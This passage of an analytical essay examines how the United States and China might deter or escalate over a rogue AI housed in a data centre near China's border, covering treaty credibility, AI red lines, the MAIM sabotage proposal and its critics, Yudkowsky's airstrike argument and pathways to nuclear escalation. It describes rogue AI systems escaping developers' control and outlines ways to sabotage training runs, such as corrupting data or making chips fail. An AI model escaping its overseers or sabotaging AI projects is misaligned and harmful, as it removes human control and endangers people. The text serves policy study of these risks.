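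North Korea is also the neighbour least likely to host a large data centre full of American chips. For Laos, Mongolia, Kazakhstan or Vietnam, China would have to make a new commitment during the crisis. That commitment might be genuine, but Washington would have no treaty, joint exercises or past statements to judge it by.

The American treaties matter in the reverse case, where China considers striking a rogue AI in a US ally. The United States has defence treaties with the Philippines (1951), South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960). In each, it declares that an armed attack on the ally in the area covered would endanger its own peace and safety, and that it would act to meet the danger in accordance with its constitutional processes. The treaty with Japan covers territory under Japanese administration, and the one with the Philippines extends to ships and aircraft in the Pacific.

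This language is weaker than China's promise to North Korea, since a president could "act" by sending supplies. None of the three treaties mentions nuclear weapons. The nuclear umbrella rests on policy statements, such as a 2018 Pentagon briefing that called these commitments "unwavering". Yet most strategists would find the American promises easier to believe, mainly because tens of thousands of American troops live in Japan and South Korea and would be in danger from the first day of a war.

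### Why anyone would believe the threat

A threat to fight for another country is hard to believe because carrying it out would do so much harm to the country that made it. During the Cold War, Europeans wondered whether an American president would sacrifice New York for one of their cities. Stationing troops on allied soil partly addressed this doubt, because an attack would kill Americans and make it harder for a president to stay out, as Digi24's *NATO 3.0, un pariu periculos* explains in its summary of a Foreign Policy analysis. China could do something similar by sending engineers or soldiers to the data centre, where they might even help to switch the AI off. If Washington struck anyway, the deaths of Chinese citizens would make it much harder for Beijing to back down.

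A threat's credibility also depends on its size. Liang reports Colby's argument that leaders will shrink from nuclear options that could cause "a catastrophe whose costs are way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". Colby was arguing for smaller American weapons, but his reasoning also applies to Beijing. It would be hard to take seriously a Chinese threat to destroy Los Angeles over a data centre in Laos, but a threat to sink the ship that fired the missile would be more credible and might be enough to deter the strike. China's threat would also be easier to believe because a strike near its border would harm it whether or not it had signed a treaty.

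The AI may weaken China's threat. Deterrence works when holding back is the safer choice. If American leaders believe that the rogue AI will kill millions of people unless they destroy it this week, the risk of a limited war with China may not stop them. Beijing would have to offer something besides the threat of punishment, such as a credible plan to shut the system down. Pride would also make compromise harder. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes the 2026 American defence strategy, which promises never to leave the country vulnerable to "nuclear blackmail", and China's white paper gives resistance to nuclear blackmail as a reason for having nuclear weapons.

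A state may leave its response vague even when it means its threat. Documents collected by the James Martin Center describe Britain as "deliberately ambiguous about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would use nuclear weapons, because Britain holds that this complicates an aggressor's calculations. President Emmanuel Macron said of France in March 2026, "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be." A precise line shows an opponent how far it can safely go. A precise response also traps the state that announced it, as Kennedy's threat of a "full retaliatory response" would have trapped him if a single missile had been launched from Cuba by mistake.

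Vagueness about the trigger is riskier in an AI emergency than in an ordinary confrontation. Britain and France have had decades to make their vital interests roughly understood, whereas American officials might have only days to work out whether a cyberattack on the data centre would bring China into a war. Beijing would do better to specify what it forbids while leaving its response vague. It could say that any foreign military attack on the neighbour will have serious consequences, but that cutting the data centre's power with the host government's agreement will not. Washington would then still have a way to act against the AI, and Chinese leaders could choose a response to a strike after seeing how much damage it had done.

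## Can the two states set red lines on AI that the other believes?

The United States and China could probably make each other believe a few red lines on AI, as long as each line concerned something the other side can see and a government can control, such as shutting foreign inspectors out of a data centre. A line on what an AI system can do is much harder to enforce, because neither government can reliably tell when the other has crossed it. The best-known proposal, MAIM, relies on a line on AI capabilities.

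### How a threat gains credibility

When carrying out a threat would hurt the state making it, that state can make the threat more believable by giving up its freedom to back down. The economist Thomas Schelling, who called this commitment, made the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy expects it to fight. Schelling added that a threat has to come with an assurance, because "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes he won't be shot if he stops.

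Congress could commit the United States to a red line on AI by passing a law that cuts off trade with any country that refuses an inspection and gives the president no power to waive it. A more extreme commitment would be to let a machine launch the response. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions. In an AI emergency this would be reckless, because a rogue AI might cause a false alarm that triggers the response.

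In a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon divided costly signals into two kinds. A leader ties his hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt him, usually by making a public promise, because voters or rivals at home will hold it against him if he breaks it. He sinks costs by taking on an expense now that he can't recover, such as that of moving troops.

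An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the US president would lose 3 units by ordering a strike and nothing by dropping the matter, so he drops it. If he has promised on television to strike, and would lose 5 by breaking the promise, the strike becomes the smaller loss and he orders it. Now suppose he makes no promise but spends 5 on moving bombers to the region. He would be down 8 if he ordered the strike and 5 if he dropped the matter, so he still drops it. The spending persuades others only because a president who didn't care would have kept the money.

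In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. In the invented case, that risk arises if the president has promised to destroy the rogue AI and Chinese leaders have promised to defend their neighbour, because neither side can then easily back down, even if both later want to.

Restrictions on chip exports are a sunk-cost signal about AI because American companies permanently lose sales. But Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions, for instance by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to be sold to China under certain conditions. Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that the United States would fight over AI systems that could be trained on chips it licenses for sale.

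Either kind of signal can also support an assurance. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could specify that its AI models must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a model without this rule. That would tie American hands, but Delaney doubts that Washington would agree to it, and Beijing would need a way to check that the models obeyed. Switching off a large American training run would be a sunk-cost assurance, since the idle chips lose money every day. But it would prove little about the following month, because the company could switch the chips back on.

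### What makes a red line usable

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI is an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Three of the conditions concern the red line itself. The other side must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, and the state that sets the line must be able to monitor it and explain it clearly. The other four are that this state has the means to respond, that it has the will to respond, that its response would hurt the other side more than crossing the line would help it, and that the other side weighs such costs at all.

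These conditions suggest four practical tests for a red line in an AI emergency. The government that sets the line has to be able to observe a crossing and attribute it to the other government. Its warning has to state the consequence, at least roughly. The other government also has to have a way to comply.

One possible red line is a limit on the size of training runs, in which AI models learn from data. Governments can measure a run's size by the number of calculations it uses. Very large runs need large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are visible to satellites. A data centre's location usually shows which country is responsible, though a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would complicate this. Washington could state a consequence in advance, such as a trade embargo, and Beijing could comply by keeping the run below the limit or stopping it.

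A limit on size may not stop developers from building dangerous models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers match today's most advanced models without big data centres. MIRI adds that a model can improve considerably after training, in ways its own developers don't foresee. The limit would therefore have to fall year by year, and each reduction would cover smaller sites that are harder to find. It is also difficult to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

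**AI-run AI research.** This red line would forbid developers to let AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. It comes closer to the danger that many researchers fear, but the evidence of a violation would be inside the company, in its logs and staff chat. The change is also gradual. A company might let AI write its code, then choose its experiments, then approve the results, and no single step would look like a reason for war. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of this process were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering was being done by coding agents. If they are right, both countries have moved some way towards the line, and no government has threatened force over it.

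Either state could easily announce a consequence for crossing a red line, but it is unclear what would count as compliance. An American company told to keep humans in charge could assign one employee to approve thousands of AI decisions a day and claim that it had complied.

**Harbouring a rogue AI.** Other countries might notice a rogue AI's intrusions quickly but take much longer to trace them. OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents, which suggests how slow tracing could be. Even if other countries traced the intrusions with confidence, a host government that had lost control of the data centre could not comply with the red line.

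Washington could fix this by tying the line to the host government's conduct. It could declare that the serious response will follow if the government is shown evidence of a rogue AI and refuses for 24 hours to cut the power or admit foreign engineers. Everyone can observe a refusal, only the government can issue one, and it can comply with a phone call. Of the three candidates, this version passes the tests most easily. It would not help if the AI had already left, and a government might doubt the evidence, especially if accepting it meant revealing its own secret projects.

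### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes MAIM as a way to deter a bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

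Hendrycks and colleagues argue from a rival's point of view. If the United States built superintelligence and lost control of it, China would be in danger along with everyone else. If the United States kept control, it could use the system to dominate China, perhaps by finding a way around China's nuclear weapons. Either outcome would threaten China, so it would sabotage the American project before completion, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. If each side expects this, neither has much reason to try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), "already describes the strategic picture", because large AI projects are easy to spy on and easy to damage.

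Possible attacks start with espionage, through which a state learns what to target. The next step is covert sabotage. Bribed employees or hackers could corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected and nobody is sure why. An open cyberattack might shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centres would go further, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider them probably unnecessary. The final step is threats against things unrelated to AI.

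They also propose measures to keep an attack from becoming a war:

- The governments would discuss these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the opening of an invasion.
- Companies would build large data centres far from cities.
- States would improve their cyber weapons so that they had less need for missiles.
- Inspectors, possibly AI systems that report only whether a site obeys the rules, would separate dangerous projects from ordinary services.
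- Both sides would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which either Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens a preventive attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Iran had no nuclear weapons, while a state that attacked American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a country that has them.

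They also argue that other states can consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Any government can make this claim, but it is legally weak because training a model is not an armed attack. MAIM also applies more to controlled projects than to rogue AI. It might discourage a government from starting a risky training run, but once a rogue AI exists, there is no bid for dominance left to deter.

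Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming that the United States leads. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and, if they did, about a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. Although he considers each claim more likely than not, the chance that all three hold is only about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgement.

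### Unclear triggers

Critics' most common objection is that nobody would know when to attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is sudden and easy to recognize. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, China has to decide which step is worth a war. Hendrycks's suggested trigger is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this comes too late, because the process might move too fast for a foreign government to notice it and respond.

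MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to get a rival to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections, or very good spies, to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws also work despite using imprecise words such as "reasonable". If talks fail, a state can use a small act of sabotage to warn the other side that it has gone too far.

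The defence of vagueness is only partly convincing. Everybody would recognize a national blackout, even if they disagreed about how large a blackout would justify a nuclear response. A country can also stay well away from that line without sacrificing anything, by leaving power grids alone, whereas AI companies would have to give up their business to stay well away from AI progress. Sabotage is also an unreliable way to send a message, because training runs are unpredictable enough that the victim may blame a software fault. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps diplomatic damage low, but a victim that mistakes sabotage for a bug doesn't learn where the line is.

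### Doubtful sabotage

MAIM also requires attacks to be effective, and MIRI doubts they would be. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Chips spread across many buildings with different owners would be harder to disable than centrifuges in one plant.

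In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A government that obeys the threat loses its project. If it defies the threat, it might be caught and attacked, and so lose the project anyway, but it might also escape detection. If being caught is about as bad as obeying, a determined government may as well continue.

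Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a rival. A rival that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on protection, which slows it down, and it may switch to less alarming methods. If it ignores every warning and fortifies its sites, others at least learn what it intends. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM is useless, but slowing a rival and revealing its intentions achieves less than deterring it. To impose a loss greater than the project itself, the attacker would have to threaten something else, such as ports or power grids, and MIRI expects that to sharply increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

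Washington might also deter Chinese sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the threat of nuclear retaliation in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review could cover a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American data centre would have to weigh the risk of future American dominance against the risk of imminent nuclear war.

### Should data centres be easy to attack?

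In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centers on resilience. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task.) A country that can absorb an attack on its AI systems has less reason to panic, and its rival has less to gain by attacking.

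*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the opposite advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable, and believe that even rumours of a fortified one could frighten a rival into acting. They think a buried project looks like an attempt to reach superintelligence before anyone can interfere, and that it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take years longer to build. Hendrycks and Khoja add that many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, which would provoke attacks with or without a doctrine.

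Distinguishing what is being protected resolves part of the disagreement. Backup power for hospitals and spare capacity for banks make a country more resilient without hiding anything, and should not alarm anyone. But Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that a rival would fear the worst about a secret training site inside a mountain. The risk of a rogue AI is another reason to avoid such sites, because protection against Chinese missiles may also slow down people trying to shut the AI off.

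But leaving data centres exposed is also risky. A state that has misread the intelligence may attack them, and the Gulf strikes showed that a government may bomb a data centre for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. No rule on how exposed data centres should be will address both problems equally well.

### Would either country start a preventive war?

States have considered preventive attacks on a rival's most important technology before. As Hendrycks and colleagues recall, American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attempt it.

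Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect restraint over AI as well. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to end the programme. The two leading AI countries also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine one going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

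The risk of preventive war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that would make such a war more or less likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the research in his newsletter, Import AI, as finding that the race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark saw a dilemma for people who advise governments, because the better they explain what AI may become, the more reason they give leaders to attack.

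MAIM has the same problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that it works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, including the claim that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or a route to dominance. But that belief is also the best motive for preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that national security officials are reaching this conclusion anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections are better than improvised attacks. This answer is reasonable if officials will reach that conclusion regardless, but it is a poor reason to spread the belief.

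In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make it safe to attack a nuclear power. An attacker could never rehearse destroying another country's whole arsenal under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If both governments accepted this, they would see losing the AI race as bad but survivable, and would have much less reason to launch a preventive attack. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that perceptions can matter more than the facts. A president who wrongly believes that China is about to neutralize American missiles may still strike.

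Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the dangers of deterrence with those of an unrestrained race. Deterrence could slow AI development and give researchers more time to make it safe. It could also become more violent over time. If companies learn to block hackers and catch saboteurs, a state will need missiles to keep its threat credible, and it might hit the wrong building because of bad intelligence. A race without deterrence could also lead to nuclear war, because each country would fear that the other was about to win. They conclude that they can't say which risk is greater. Nobody else has shown which is greater either, so governments should be wary of adopting MAIM on the grounds that the alternative must be worse.

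Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, and use a simple game to explain why it might hold. They argue that racing alone is less rewarding than it looks, since the winner may lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone. They therefore reject the common picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In their game, both countries get 3 points if neither races and 1 point each if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. A country that expects restraint gains nothing by racing, but a country that expects a race should still join it, because 1 is better than 0. In such a game, convincing evidence that the other side has stopped racing is more useful than a threat to bomb it.

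### Yudkowsky's argument for accepting the risk of nuclear war

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for enforcing a red line by force in a March 2023 article for TIME. He believes that if anyone builds AI much more intelligent than people under present conditions, everyone will die. He called for an international ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a state outside the agreement violated the ban. He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

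Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes on data centres would be conventional, and the nuclear risk would come from the target's possible response. He has no government post, and no state has adopted his position.

The argument does not depend on Yudkowsky's certainty that AI will kill everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strike carries a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, for an expected loss of 50 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so the strike would break even by lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Many people who think Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic would still put the chance of extinction from superintelligence above that.

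A strike is justified only if it lowers the danger, and destroying a data centre may just delay that danger by a year. The probabilities are also guesses, and a rule that permits bombing over a guessed half-percent risk would permit many wars. Russia or China could already use it to justify attacks on American companies. Above all, the country under attack would probably not share the guess, or it would have stopped the training run itself. It would see an attack on its property over a danger it doesn't believe in, and respond to that. The threat is therefore most likely to lead to war with governments that the warnings have failed to persuade.

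In November 2025, MIRI researchers tried to supply the missing agreement by publishing a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, well below most estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Countries would register and monitor clusters of more than about 16 high-end AI chips, and stop research that could lead to superintelligence. Members could act against a forbidden project, with military force if necessary. Because the limits would apply to every country, including the two sponsors, the treaty would be fairer than a threat by one rival against another. *Refining MAIM* had already argued for red lines at this earlier stage, on chip production or large concentrations of computing power, because these are easier to monitor than a model's abilities.

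Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. MIRI's draft addresses part of this by providing for monitoring and the use of force. The amount of monitoring required is a harder objection to meet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets. A limit on all large training runs would remove the need to distinguish between the uses, but inspectors would still have to enter military data centres to count the chips. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and counting large clusters would then no longer be enough.

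### How American limits look from Beijing

China publicly supports international rules on AI but opposes rules that would hold it back. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organization for AI cooperation.

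Some Chinese scientists have gone further and endorsed specific red lines. In March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a joint statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to the line on AI-run research that Hendrycks later proposed, and it did not come from the US government. But the signatories spoke for themselves and made no threat of force.

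Chinese officials have reasons to suspect that limits on AI proposed by the United States are a trap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and its stated aim is dominance. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, under which the United States would win a healthy lead, slow down to make its AI safe, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The plan would show a Chinese official that at least one influential American saw safety rules as something to impose after winning. If Washington then proposed a cap on training runs, the official might ask whether American companies had already finished the runs they needed.

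Doubts about superintelligence would deepen the suspicion. According to Delaney, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. People who think the danger is imaginary will look for another motive behind a demand to stop. Rendall and colleagues also find that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, and warn that American talk of a race could start one.

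Americans have the same fear about China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware, so "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage". Each side can therefore read the other's proposal for mutual restraint as a trick, and a sincere offer would be worded much like a dishonest one.

A state could distinguish a sincere proposal from a trap by making a sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of them. Washington and Beijing could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, though each would have to check that the methods didn't also make the other's AI more powerful. A limit on training would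 require a greater sacrifice to be believed. Chinese officials would find it much harder to call a US proposal a trap if it forced an American company to stop training first and let Chinese inspectors watch.

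## How could a strike on a neighbour's territory lead to war between them?

An American strike on a data centre in a country bordering China could lead to war in two ways. Chinese leaders might mistake it for an attack on China while the missile was still in the air. Or they might understand it correctly and retaliate as they had promised, starting a series of reprisals that neither government knew how to end. Either would be inadvertent escalation, in which a government widens a conflict by doing something it did not expect to have that effect. The events below continue the invented case, but the satellites, radars and missiles are real.

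### Before the launch

If Washington gave the host government 48 hours to cut the site's power, Chinese officials would see the ultimatum, American embassy staff leaving, and American requests to fly over nearby countries. They might conclude that the AI was a pretext and that Washington wanted a military foothold on their border. The crisis would be easiest to stop at this point, because the host government or Chinese engineers could still shut down the site. But Beijing would also know from the deadline how long it had to send its own soldiers there.

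American forces then begin to move. China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance by the end of 2024, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). These satellites would probably detect bombers arriving on Guam and a carrier changing course, but not what the bombers were carrying. Acton (2020) warns in *Is It a Nuke?* that nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to tell apart, especially before launch. Bombers on Guam would also be well placed for a war over Taiwan.

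As a natural precaution, China might move mobile missiles out of their bases, and analysts in Washington could read that as preparation for an attack. Experienced officials can add to the risk of misreading even when they see it. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of 2023 wargames about two fictional nuclear rivals, players sent extra surveillance forces to the region even though they knew the rival might misread the move.

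A small force and a private message to Beijing would help keep a strike from leading to war. The message has a weak precedent, since China notified the United States before it fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. China also has an agreement with Russia to give notice of some launches, but the US Department of Defense reports that China has shown no interest in a regular arrangement with Washington.

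### Launch and detection

A missile's route matters as much as its target. Joshua Pollack, a nuclear weapons specialist, described the possible routes in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Revenge of Geography* (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). Missiles fired from Montana at North Korea or China would cross Russia, which has an early-warning network and a doctrine of launching on warning. A missile aimed at Laos would cross Russia and then China, and for most of its flight Chinese officers would have good reason to think China was the target.

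A submarine in the Pacific can fire missiles that avoid Russia, though Pollack estimated that one based in Washington State would first have to sail at least 2,500 nautical miles. Bombers can take almost any route, and a president can recall them, but they take hours to arrive. Aircraft can reach Laos over Thailand or Vietnam, but some host countries have no good route. Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so any attacker would have to cross one of them.

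China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars then track the missile from thousands of kilometres away. The US Department of Defense believes that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its own missiles before the incoming ones exploded. If China launched because of a false warning, it would break its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, even though its leaders believed they were keeping it.

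If the American missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, the satellite alert uses up four of them, and the radars need more time to work out where the missile is going. Xi Jinping has to decide how to respond in the minutes that remain, since only he, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a Chinese nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional time for such decisions at 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut it to less than ten, and leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first idea they hear.

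The National Research Council's *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008) examines what might happen if the United States fired a conventional missile at one country and another mistook it for a nuclear attack on itself. It finds that the danger comes from partial information, when a satellite reports a launch before any radar can predict the missile's course. A country that detects nothing has nothing to overreact to, and one that tracks the missile well can see that it is heading elsewhere. China has acquired its early-warning satellites since the report and is still refining the system, so it may now be passing through the dangerous stage.

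The committee also concluded that a ballistic missile, the type people most associate with nuclear war, is comparatively easy to interpret because its path is predictable. Observers can't be certain what a glider or aircraft is targeting until it strikes.

On the whole, the National Research Council committee thought that others had overstated the danger that a missile launch would be misread. It argued that a country that saw one missile approaching would have every reason to doubt that the United States was starting a nuclear war with it. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, took a similar view of American interceptors fired at a North Korean missile. He told The National Interest that there was "no reason to believe that threat identification could be a problem" for Russia.

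These arguments are reassuring about a single conventional missile, although Chinese crews lack the decades of practice that Russian crews have had. They are much less reassuring about HEMP, because an attacker might open a nuclear war with a single HEMP explosion, so the absence of other missiles would be little evidence that the strike was limited. Washington's best safeguard would be to tell Beijing the time, launch area and target beforehand, so that Chinese radars could check the claim during the flight. However, Beijing could then warn the host state or try to shoot the missile down.

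### Damage on both sides of the border

When the missile hits the data centre, Chinese officers learn that it was not aimed at China. The strike may still harm China, however. A nuclear weapon could do so through fallout or an electromagnetic pulse, while a conventional missile could stray into China or kill Chinese technicians at the site.

The worst damage would be to equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. A radar that guides air defences may also warn of nuclear attack, and a communications network may carry orders to both kinds of missile unit. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes "misinterpreted warning", in which a state mistakes an attack on such equipment for preparation for nuclear war. Acton was writing about deliberate attacks during a conventional war. In the invented case, an American HEMP weapon might knock out the equipment by accident,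 and Chinese commanders would have no quick way to tell whether the damage was deliberate.

The rogue AI could add to the confusion. Texts connected to the Chinese military recommend cyberattacks early in a conflict to cripple the enemy's command and surveillance systems, according to the US Department of Defense. Chinese officers who found an intruder in their networks on the night of the strike would think a war was starting, because they might have started one the same way. Even if the intruder were the AI, proving that could take days.

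To calm Beijing, Washington could announce that the operation was over, withdraw its forces and share its evidence about the AI. The announcement would be honest only if Washington believed the AI was gone. If a copy appeared in the next province, American officials would want a second strike, and Beijing would start to wonder how many more would follow.

### Soldiers at the same building

Both countries would have reasons to send troops into the host state. American commandos might go in to destroy surviving machines and collect records showing where copies had gone. Chinese troops might cross the border to protect Chinese citizens, control the flow of refugees or secure the site themselves.

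Beijing could mistake a one-night American raid for the start of an occupation, and Washington could suspect that Chinese soldiers had come to keep the AI for their own government. If the two forces met outside the same building at night, a nervous lieutenant could start a battle that neither president had ordered. The two governments would prevent this if they agreed on who may enter, and engineers from a country they both trusted might be the easiest choice.

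### Retaliation and the pressure to go further

Suppose China keeps its promise in a limited way and sinks the ship that fired the missile, killing hundreds of American sailors. The president's advisers recommend destroying the Chinese launchers, which can still fire at other ships.

At this point, a limited conflict could begin to threaten China's nuclear forces. The missiles that sank the ship might be DF-26s, which can carry conventional or nuclear warheads. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, warns that because China mixes its conventional and nuclear missile forces, the American way of fighting could lead to inadvertent escalation. If the Americans attacked the missiles to protect their fleet, they might unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent.

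The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2017) argues in *Would China Go Nuclear?* that a conventional war could lead China to fear that the United States was trying to disarm it, or was preparing a nuclear attack to do so. American strikes on missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems would add to this fear. Part of the threat would be real, and wartime pessimism would make it seem larger. Chinese leaders might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option, despite their pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

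A country feels this pressure most when it has fewer weapons and thinks it could lose them quickly. China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads at the end of 2024, and AI Frontiers puts the American arsenal at 3,700. More than 100 of China's missiles are probably in silos, which can't move. CNN Indonesia's *China Takut AI Amerika Bisa Sangat Cepat Hancurkan Nuklir Beijing* (2026) reports growing fear in China that American AI could help destroy Chinese nuclear sites almost instantly. If Beijing already suspected that the rogue AI was an American weapon, that fear would be strongest while American missiles were hitting Chinese launchers.

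Xi might also doubt his own commanders. The US Department of Defense believes that corruption cases against senior officers have reduced Chinese leaders' confidence in the military leadership. This doubt could help if it made Xi slow to believe an alarm, but it could also make him fear that fewer of his missiles would survive or work than his generals claimed.

American officials would feel pressure too. China almost certainly plans to attack satellites in a war with the United States, and some American satellites serve both conventional operations and nuclear warning. Acton describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state fears losing the systems it would need to reduce the harm from a nuclear war. Officials who expected to lose these satellites soon might argue for acting while they still had them.

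Automation could speed up the exchange. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles, or automatic responses to a cyberattack, could set off unintended escalation. It also warns that people tend to trust a computer's recommendations too readily. In an AI emergency, an automated system might retaliate against China for an intrusion by the rogue AI.

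The two governments could still stop if they confined the fighting to the sea and left each other's mainland launchers, satellites and command networks alone. But missiles from those launchers could sink another ship. Commanders would have to accept losses they knew how to prevent, and a president would have to explain that decision to the sailors' families.

### Three versions of the case

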